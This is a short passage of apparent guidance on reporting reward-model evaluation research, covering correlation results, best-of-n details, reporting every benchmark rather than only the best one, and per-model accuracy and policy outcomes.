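| Result | Pearson correlation of 0.68, 95% interval 0.26 to 0.89 |
| Reliability | Estimates for accuracy and NDR, each with an interval |

For best-of-n sampling, the paper should also give n and the number of candidates in the pool. If the researcher tried several accuracy measures or benchmarks, the paper should report the correlation for each, not just the highest.

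A paper should also report the accuracy and policy outcome of each reward model. Malik and colleagues do this for their 17 PPO experiments, so readers can check how much the correlation depends on the worst reward model.
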